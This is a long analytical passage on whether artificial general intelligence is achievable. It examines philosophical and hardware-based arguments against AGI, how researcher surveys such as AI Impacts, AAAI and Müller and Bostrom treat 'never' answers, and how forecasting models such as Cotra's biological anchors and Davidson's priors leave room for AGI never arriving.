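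The argument confuses the hardest cases of a problem with the case at hand. SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, is NP-hard in general, but a fast method solves every case in which each condition involves at most two of the values. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, complains more broadly that complexity theory describes deterministic, fully general solutions and is of no practical use for understanding the limits of AI. The objection about determinism doesn't apply to this theorem, which also covers randomised methods, but the objection about full generality does.

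Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of building AGI, because real engineers work under worse conditions than their hypothetical engineer, Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that Ingenia's perfect data make the task easier, but allowing an arbitrary data distribution 𝒟 may make it harder, so the result does not bound the difficulty of the real task.

Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of "human-like". People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they see have regularities that random images lack. The proof would have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn despite this structure.

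The most promising repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms by hand, including ones that scramble their input beyond recovery, such as cryptographic hash functions. Some human behaviour would then be impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute every algorithm, and adds that people who do long calculations usually write down the steps. Learning becomes easier when the data include those steps, and without them the task becomes artificial, like predicting a cipher's output without its secret key. Other people could not do that either, so failing at it would not make a machine less intelligent than a person.

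A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in leanings that make a learning method find some patterns more easily than others. No method is best across all possible problems, but a method can suit a particular problem very well. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they look for the same small features all over a picture. The proof would have to show that no method suits human behaviour in the same way. Children are a reason to doubt that this can be shown, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. Van Rooij could reply that evolution shaped children's brains, but a brain shaped by evolution is a learner with a good inductive bias.

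Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved that machines cannot learn human behaviour with a feasible amount of computation. He doesn't claim that they can, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

### Minds, bodies and organisms

Other critics deny that a computer program could do what a mind does, a possibility the theorem allows. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. In their view, such a system keeps changing, reacts differently in different contexts and never settles into a pattern that past data can represent. They conclude that no mathematical model of it can be accurate enough for a computer to reproduce its behavior, so no computer can have its abilities.

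The argument assumes that engineers must model the system that has an ability before they can reproduce the ability. That holds for an exact copy of a brain, but it is doubtful for anything less. Weather simulations diverge from the real weather within a few weeks but still produce recognisable weather. A simulated brain that soon diverged from its original might similarly go on thinking, only with different thoughts. Engineers also don't need to model the brain at all. Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would not master human conversation, but language models learned to hold long, open-ended conversations without anyone writing equations for how people talk.

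*Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), by the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, revives an argument by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s. Dreyfus argued that programmers could never write down much of what humans know because it is tacit. People can ride a bicycle, for example, without being able to explain how. Fjelland accepts that neural networks can learn tacit skills from examples, as the program AlphaGo did with the board game Go. But Go is an idealised world with fixed rules, and Fjelland argues that a computer without a body, a childhood or a culture cannot understand the world people live in.

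One reply is that people who live in that world have described it in a great deal of text and video, and a machine can learn from their descriptions. Testing is needed to find out how much it misses by learning this way. Fjelland's premise also does not rule out AGI in a robot that grew up among people, which would have a body and something like a childhood.

The American philosopher John Searle's argument concerns whether computers can understand, rather than what they can do. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for answering one string of Chinese symbols with another. Readers outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of the Chinese. Searle held that a computer is in the same position because it too only handles symbols by rule. In his view, understanding comes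 from the brain's biological powers, and simulating a brain doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

Many philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and room. This dispute matters much more for whether a machine could have a mind than for AGI as companies define it, because Searle's room answers every question correctly. Searle also said that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

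In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that algorithms lack abilities that organisms have because they are alive. Organisms build and maintain themselves, so they have goals of their own, beginning with staying alive, whereas people give an algorithm both its goal and the environment it works in. An organism also has to decide which of countless vague problems matter, while an algorithm works on problems that somebody has already defined. This resembles Mueller's point that no single measure of success covers every task. Jaeger concludes that "true" AGI is extremely unlikely within the present algorithmic approach.

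One argument that AGI cannot be built rests on the premise that general intelligence requires the kind of agency living things have. But employees mostly work toward goals other people chose, and nobody thinks this makes them unintelligent.

### The brain as an existence proof

The standard reply to all these critics starts, as Minsky did, with the fact that general intelligence already exists in a physical object, the human brain. Anyone who thinks matter cannot be intelligent has to account for the brain.

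The human brain also shows that intelligence can run on little power. A commenter on the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* calculated that an intelligence equivalent to an IQ of 200 could be trained on at most 3 megawatt-hours, or about $30 of energy. The figure is about right for a human brain, which uses some 20 watts and would take 17 years to consume that much. But it covers only the brain's own learning, not the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced its design or the work of parents and teachers.

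The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that a digital computer can have it. Searle and Jaeger can both accept this existence proof and say that it applies only to machines with the relevant properties of brains or organisms. The brain also doesn't show that engineers can find a suitable design with the resources they have. Van Rooij and colleagues make this point by citing the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

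### The limits of chips

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) examines the cost of building AGI, starting from the premise that computation is physical. Tim Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods for running large models on less hardware. A chip has to move data from memory to where it does the arithmetic, which takes much more time and energy as the distance grows. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with memory. Designers could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic power, but memory could not supply data fast enough to use it.

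Dettmers next argues that, in general, steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. For years, graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, also improved exponentially, which offset AI's growing need for resources. According to Dettmers, their performance for the price peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time gains, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expected the last big gains, from arranging chips better within racks, to run out in 2026 or 2027, and gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". He also rejects runaway self-improvement, because a superintelligence would need exponentially growing resources too.

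Dan Fu of Together AI, which sells computing for AI, replied within days. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. The models in use at the time had also been trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effects of newer hardware.

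Raising a chip's utilization from 20% to 100% is a fivefold gain that can happen only once. Dettmers gives no figure for the resources each step of progress requires, but if every step needed ten times as much as the last, a fivefold gain would not be enough for even one. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that designing models, software and chips together can turn separate twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would be enough for two such steps, so these replies postpone Dettmers's limit but do not remove it.

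Companies can also keep scaling by spending more, at least for a while. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected 50 gigawatts to be added in 2027. It was less sure about 2028, but the main risk it named for American construction was a freeze on permits in Texas, not a physical limit on chips. The construction shows that investors still expect scaling to be profitable, though they may be wrong.

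The larger gap in Dettmers's argument is that he doesn't estimate how much computing power AGI needs. A ceiling on computing power rules out AGI only if AGI needs more than the ceiling allows, and the models released since his essay are much stronger than those he was judging. His conclusion that AGI will never arrive also depends partly on his definition, which requires AGI to do physical work. He thinks data for training robots is too expensive to collect. That objection would not apply to METR's definition, which covers only cognitive tasks.

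### Doing the work without the same kind of mind

Most of these arguments, even if they are sound, leave room for machines that do most of what people are paid to do.

| Argument | What it would establish if sound | Could a machine still match people at most work? |
|---|---|---|
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Nobody can afford to learn human-like behaviour from samples of it | Yes, if it learned in other ways or worked unlike a person |
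| Landgrebe and Smith | No computer can reproduce the abilities of the brain | Only where the work is stable and predictable |
| Fjelland | A computer with no body or upbringing cannot understand the human world | Not where the work needs common sense about everyday life |
| Searle | Running a program is not enough for understanding | Yes |
| Jaeger | Algorithms cannot have goals of their own | Yes, if people set the goals |
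| Dettmers | Computing power will soon stop growing cheaply enough to drive progress | Yes for much office work, doubtful for most physical work |

Under the learning theorem's criterion, a program succeeds only if people might have done the same thing, so a chess engine could fail by playing better moves than any grandmaster would consider. Employers mostly care whether the work is good. The theorem does not apply to a machine that learns by trying tasks and checking the results, because that machine does not depend on copying people. The exceptions are jobs such as nursing and negotiation, where doing the work well depends partly on anticipating how people will behave.

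Landgrebe and Smith's argument and Fjelland's would rule out the most, so they are the easiest to test. If computers cannot master conversation or everyday common sense, they should keep failing at jobs that require either, however much developers spend. Searle's argument cannot be tested this way, because a machine without understanding could behave exactly like one that had it.

Dettmers still expects AI to do a great deal of work. Five weeks after his essay on AGI, he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that people who did not learn to use them would be left behind. In the same post, he said he had spent more than 100 hours building an agent system for his email, then timed himself and found that he was faster with ordinary Gmail. He and Fu debated their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast. They still disagreed about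 hardware but agreed that AI's impact would come from its usefulness and how widely people adopted it.

Jaeger also argues that because true agency in machines is so unlikely, policy discussion should concentrate on the dangers and opportunities of today's narrow AI. But his argument gives no reason to expect AI to stay narrow. A system that only imitated intelligence could still replace most office workers, and a government that had planned only for narrow tools would be unprepared.

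## Surveys of AI researchers, and how they treat the answer “never”

Theoretical arguments have not settled whether people can build AGI, so critics and forecasters also cite what AI researchers believe. Critics have relied on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States. The society ran the survey for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025) and received 475 responses, about 20% from students. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research.

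Of these respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

### A question about method

A March 2025 Tech Policy Press article uses the 76% to argue that AGI is unlikely in the near term, and its headline includes the question of why policymakers act otherwise. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a news report from the same month, contrasts the figure with predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

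But the question was about one method, not about when AGI will arrive or whether another method could produce it. Two researchers with opposite views could both have answered "very unlikely", one because they think no computer will ever match a human mind, and the other because they expect AGI in 2029 from a technique nobody has invented yet. Hassabis, who expects AGI soon but sees research problems still to solve, might have given that answer too.

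The 76% figure supports the claim that AGI is "not imminent" only if finding a new method would take a long time. That is a reasonable guess, but the respondents did not make it. It is also unclear which later techniques would count as scaling up a "current" approach.

The 77% figure is even weaker evidence because it measures a preference. A researcher who thought AGI was close and dangerous would have had more reason to put acceptable risk first.

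Barfield quotes Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, whose doubts went beyond the survey question. Kersting said it would take computers "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence. The remark combines a distant date with doubt about whether it is possible at all, and answers to a question about scaling cannot be used to tell the two apart.

### How the AI Impacts surveys arrive at a date

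AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known surveys that ask for dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues answered. AI Impacts asked them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

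The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The 2016 survey had put that date at 2061 and the 2022 survey at 2060, so the forecast moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier in little more than one. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The 2023 respondents had not seen any of the models of the past three years, so the 2047 date is now mainly of historical interest.

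Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional on no event such as a world war halting research. This assumption does not imply that HLMI is possible, so someone who believed that no machine could match a person could accept it and still answer "never".

Grace and colleagues turned the answers into a date in three steps:

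1. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a date and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, as closely as they could to those three points. The curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%.
3. For each year, they averaged the heights of everyone's curves. The headline date is the year when that average passes 50%.

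The second step cannot represent the answer "never", because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. No such curve can describe a person who sees a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limitation in their own 2019 survey, which used the same kind of curve, and suspect that it partly explains why their combined forecast rose so steeply.

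Some respondents in 2023 typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years and found that their results did not depend on the exact number. The substitution distorts the results little for a respondent who completely rules out AGI, because a probability curve that starts to rise in 100 million years stays at zero throughout this century and so lowers the average probability for those years.

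Curve fitting represents partial disbelievers less accurately. A researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 50, but think the chance will never reach 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve matches the first two answers but reaches 90% after about a century, so it leaves out the researcher's doubt that the chance will ever get that high.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, found this pattern in the real data. Where the gamma curve fitted badly, it tended to match two of the three answers closely and miss the one at 10% or 90%. Using curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined forecast. The gamma curve therefore has little effect on the headline date, but it hides how many respondents doubted that HLMI would ever come.

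### How many researchers say "never"

Adamczewski's table of raw answers allows a rough count of the "never" answers, because each one counts as 100 million years and a few of them dominate any average. Besides HLMI, the survey asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average answer for when this would be 90% likely was about a million years, which implies that roughly one in 100 respondents typed "never". For HLMI, the share is about one in 200.

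The other half of the sample, who gave probabilities for fixed dates, expressed more doubt. At least 15% of them gave full automation no chance within 50 years, and the median probability was 10%. These respondents were not asked about later dates, so a zero does not necessarily mean "never". The published date for a 50% chance of full automation, 2116, is well beyond those 50 years, so for this half of the sample it depends on the shape of the fitted curves.

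An earlier survey made "never" much easier to choose. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI more loosely, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist, or ticked a box marked "never".

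| Chance of HLMI | Median year among those who gave one | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 people (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 people (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 people (16.5%) |

A tick in the bottom row, at 90%, means that the respondent saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would never arrive, not that they thought it impossible. Only the seven people who ticked the box at 50% thought HLMI would probably never arrive.

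Müller and Bostrom published the "never" answers but left them out of the medians. This makes little difference to the 50% date of 2040, since only seven people gave that answer. But one respondent in six answered "never" for the 90% date, and counting those answers as later than any named date would move the median past 2075.

Answers to another question on the same form cast doubt on the count of "never" answers. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. More than 20 respondents must have misread one of the questions or held views that are hard to reconcile.

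The wording of the question may matter even more. Müller and Bostrom reprint a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking 50 years since the workshop there that launched AI as a field. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", 41% said never. Of 110 who voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, only 14% said never. Someone who doubts that a machine could have feelings might answer "never" to the first question and still expect machines to do most jobs.

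Surveys of the public raise the same difficulty. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. Its headline forecast is a median of five years from 2023 until the arrival of sentient AI, which could feel happiness or suffering. That forecast includes no figure for people who think sentient AI will never arrive. Because "never" is not a number of years, researchers computing a median must either rank it after every date or leave it out. If a third of a sample said "never" and the researchers left them out, a median of five years would mean that only a third of the whole sample expected sentient AI that soon.

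### Two wordings, two dates

An experiment in Grace and colleagues' survey is directly relevant to the critics' complaint about asking "when". Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

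Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in 2019, when people who had to name years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who had to name probabilities. To express disbelief, a respondent asked for a probability can enter zero, but one asked for a year has to type a word into a box meant for a number. Critics would predict this result if asking "when" leads people to neglect "whether". Alternatively, the dates on the form may have served as anchors, with 40 years making a distant arrival seem more natural. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

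The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is larger still. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, respondents also had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automating all labour seem harder.

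Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and merges them, which gives a median date of 2073. Of seven later publications that quoted either of the original dates, Adamczewski found that six gave only the HLMI date, 2047, and none gave only the later one, 2116. The date a minister hears therefore depends on which of two nearly identical questions an adviser cites.

Even the merged date hides how much respondents disagreed. Adamczewski estimates that a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

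### Who answers

People who think AGI is a confused idea may not fill in a questionnaire about when it will arrive. Hubert Dreyfus, whose argument about tacit knowledge Fjelland revived, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, telling them that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and 31% replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on AGI or its risks, 29% among the 100 most cited authors in AI and 10% among members of a Greek AI association.

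*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from the AGI conferences and only 29 from the list of most cited authors. The median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040 in the first group and 2050 in the second. Müller and Bostrom tried to measure nonresponse bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied. Only three then answered, and their answers gave no sign that nonrespondents expected HLMI later, but that is too small a sample to settle the question.

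Grace and colleagues did more to prevent self-selection. They kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of the people they reached responded. They also checked whether the people who didn't respond held different views, and found no sign of a difference large enough to change the results much.

The AAAI survey may lean the other way, since most of its respondents were academics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If so, a survey of universities will find more doubt than a survey of AI companies, even if neither group knows more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of its sample, largely junior AI professionals, expected HLMI by 2030.

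### Asking "whether" before "when"

In a newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of people over time, made up of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds, in which experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

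The institute also asked for the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million award. The median among 339 experts was 60%, but a quarter gave at least 81% and another quarter 30% or less. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that AI helped to settle one of the seven in November 2026. If experts disagreed this much about a single well-defined achievement, a combined date for something as loosely defined as AGI cannot represent a shared opinion.

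In the panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, panellists first gave the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it would. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

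The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of AGI at 80%. Assuming AGI happens, the median year for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

This is much closer to what critics ask for, because the first stage allows for failure. But the remaining 20% combines the possibilities that AGI never arrives, that it arrives after 2100, and that it arrives while half the panel still disputes the name. A panellist who is certain that machines will do all office work by 2060 could still doubt that most colleagues would call those machines AGI.

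The institute also dropped the condition when it announced the result, writing in the heading that experts expect AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute had made a similar mistake with the panel's first round, when it asked what share of panellists would later judge that AI had followed a rapid path, then reported the answers as the probability of that path. It corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

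### Where the doubt goes

Each of these surveys of researchers let respondents express some doubt about AGI, but the researchers handled that doubt in different ways.

| Survey | How a respondent could express doubt that AGI will ever come | Where the doubt ended up |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 2025 | By calling scaling unlikely to work | Among doubts about present methods |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | By typing "never", or entering 0% for every date | In curves that still climb to 100% |
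| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | By ticking "never" | In a separate table, outside the medians |
| Expert panel, 2026 | By giving a low chance of AGI before 2100 | Among forecasts of late arrival or of disagreement over the name |

The charge that discussion of dates skips feasibility is too strong for the surveys themselves, but about right for the headlines drawn from them. The AAAI question is the clearest case of a survey question about something other than whether AGI is possible, and there the critics drew the headline. AI Impacts and the expert panel did ask about feasibility, but only up to a date, so their results don't separate "impossible" from "a long way off".

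The surveys also do not support a claim that many AI researchers think AGI is impossible. The share who say "never" ranges from under 1% to 41%, and the highest figure comes from a 20-year-old vote on simulating every aspect of human intelligence. When Müller and Bostrom offered "never" as an option and asked about AI that could do ordinary work, about 4% of respondents thought it would probably never happen.

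A better survey would keep the panel's two stages, then ask anyone who gives AGI less than a 100% chance whether the obstacle is a law of nature, the cost, the lack of a good method or a government decision to stop. These obstacles call for different policies, such as monitoring the price of computing power if a government expects AGI to cost too much, or writing a ban if it expects a ban to work.

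## Forecasting models, and where they leave room for AGI never arriving

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AGI would arrive and then when, and a forecasting model can keep the two questions apart in the same way. Let q be the probability that AGI never arrives. Let G(t) be the probability that it arrives by year t if it is achievable. The overall chance of AGI by year t is then:

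F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

Suppose that G reaches 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050, rising steadily in between. Someone with no doubt that AGI is achievable would put the median arrival date, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, at 2035. Someone who puts q at 0.3 multiplies both figures by 0.7, which gives 35% by 2035 and 56% by 2050. That person's median is about 2046, when G reaches 71%, because 0.7 × 71% is about 50%.

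| q | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2050 | Median date | Chance of never, if AGI has not come by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 2035 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 72% | 2038 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 56% | 2046 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | None | 67% |

If q, the probability that AGI never arrives, is 0.5, the overall chance of AGI approaches 50% but never reaches it, so the forecast has no median date. With a higher q, the chance levels off below 50%. A forecaster with q at 0.5 still sees a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2035, and few governments would ignore a one-in-four chance of war.

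The last column can be worked out by counting 100 equally likely futures. With q = 0.3, AGI arrives by 2035 in 35 of them, later in another 35 and never in 30. If 2035 passes without AGI, the first 35 drop out, and AGI never arrives in 30 of the remaining 65, or 46%. It arrives by 2050 in 21 of the 65, or 32%. A forecaster who began with q = 0 would still put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 60%. Forecasters who leave q out can therefore respond to a missed date only by choosing a later one, and they never come to doubt that people can build AGI.

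### A weight on "none of the above"

One influential model includes a probability for this doubt. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on the risks of AI, compared training TAI with several quantities from biology and gave each comparison a weight.

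| Anchor | Computation that training would need | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a person's brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Enough for a network larger than the brain to learn from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Enough for such a network if it had only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
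| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | About what all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them as simple as a tiny worm, and that each performed 10,000 arithmetic operations a second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

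The last row is this model's q. Cotra kept it at 10% because machine learning had already matched some skills that evolution strongly selected for, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took less computation than evolution used in one second. She thought 25% was defensible but did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more, though she said she might be missing some arguments.

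Van Rooij and colleagues have since argued that nobody can feasibly find a human-like program by learning. Their claim resembles one item on Cotra's list of ways every anchor could fail, the possibility that training would get stuck among astronomically many bad solutions. A reader who accepts their theorem should put almost all the weight on the last row. Guerzhoy disputes the theorem, and anyone persuaded by that rebuttal has no reason to change the weight.

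Cotra assumed that if no anchor sufficed, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* lists the resulting forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 10% weight on no anchor sufficing therefore accounts for about half of the roughly 20% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100. The other half covers cases where one of the anchors is right but the computation stays unaffordable until after 2100. If Cotra had raised the 10% weight to 25% and shrunk the other weights in proportion, the chance by 2052 would have been about 42%.

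Her q covers cost at the level of 2020's methods, but not the possibility that computing stops getting cheaper. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. If prices keep falling for long enough, any finite requirement becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. But a slowdown in chips is far likelier than a meteor, as Dettmers's essay shows, and the model should have included its probability.

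The model's date was too late. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra expected the effective computation behind the best systems, counting better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model and got a median of 2030. Cotra's error was in G, and correcting it brings the date forward by decades without changing the 10%.

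### Counting years of failure

A forecaster could also ignore how AI works and consider only how long people have tried to build AGI. Davidson did this for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). According to Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, he counted from 1956, when AI began as a field, and defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The model treats AGI research as a sequence of trials, each of which may be a calendar year or a given amount of research or computing, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

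Suppose a forecaster using a simple rule of this kind in 1956 gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the first year and, after n years of failure, a chance of 1/(100 + n) of arriving in the next. After 70 years of failure, the chance is 1 in 170 for the next year and 5.6% for the next ten years. The yearly chance shrinks so slowly that the total chance of AGI arriving still climbs to 100% if the trials go on forever, so q = 0 however often people fail.

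Davidson also tried a version that gives some probability to AGI being impossible. Under the simple rule, a forecaster who in 1956 saw a 20% chance that AGI was impossible should have raised it to 30% by now, because seven decades without AGI are a little more likely if AGI is impossible than if it is possible. Allowing for impossibility in this way lowers the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 5.6% to 3.9%.

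The method's weakness is that it counts 2025 as the same sort of failure as 1975, although AI could do far more by 2025. It is a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the technology, so Davidson's 8% is of little use in judging a forecast that takes the past five years into account.

### Necessary steps and alternative routes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made the most sceptical of the well-known forecasts, a 0.4% chance. They listed steps in software, hardware, and society and politics that would all have to succeed by 2043, estimated the chance of each given success in the earlier ones, and multiplied the estimates. Multiplying many probabilities can give a small result even when each one is fairly high. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give 0.6%, and ten with an 80% chance each give 11%.

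The 0.4% estimate is the probability that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will exist by 2043, so it does not support the claim that nobody can build AGI. The other 99.6% includes futures in which AGI arrives in 2044, or in which superhuman AGI exists by 2043 but costs more than the people it would replace. In the formula, 0.4% fits a forecaster with q = 0 who expects AGI late, and also one with q = 0.9 who gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving by 2043 if it is achievable.

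Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is also right only if every step is necessary. If there are two independent routes to AGI and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar criticism of Cotra's model, according to Astral Codex Ten. He expected AGI sooner because either deep learning would get there quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could answer that some steps, such as making enough cheap chips, are necessary on every route. Much of the gap between low and high values of q comes from whether forecasters list obstacles or routes.

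### Questions with an open end

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has no model of AGI. It asks for a date, and its date questions can have an open upper end, so a forecaster can leave some probability beyond the last year on the scale. Someone with q = 0.3 would put at least 30% there. This correctly makes the median later, which is an advantage over the curves that AI Impacts fitted to its survey answers. But the probability beyond the scale covers both "very late" and "never", and the median doesn't show how much belongs to each.

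Sarma and colleagues report that the community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. If that median counts the probability placed beyond the end of the scale, the forecasters collectively give "never" at most a 50% chance. But they are forecasting something narrower than AGI, because a question needs criteria that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues point out that checkable targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the dates earlier than those in surveys.

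The scoring also gives forecasters little reward for thinking about q, because one who expects AGI in 2033 can be proved right that year, while one who expects it never to arrive has to wait until the question closes.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

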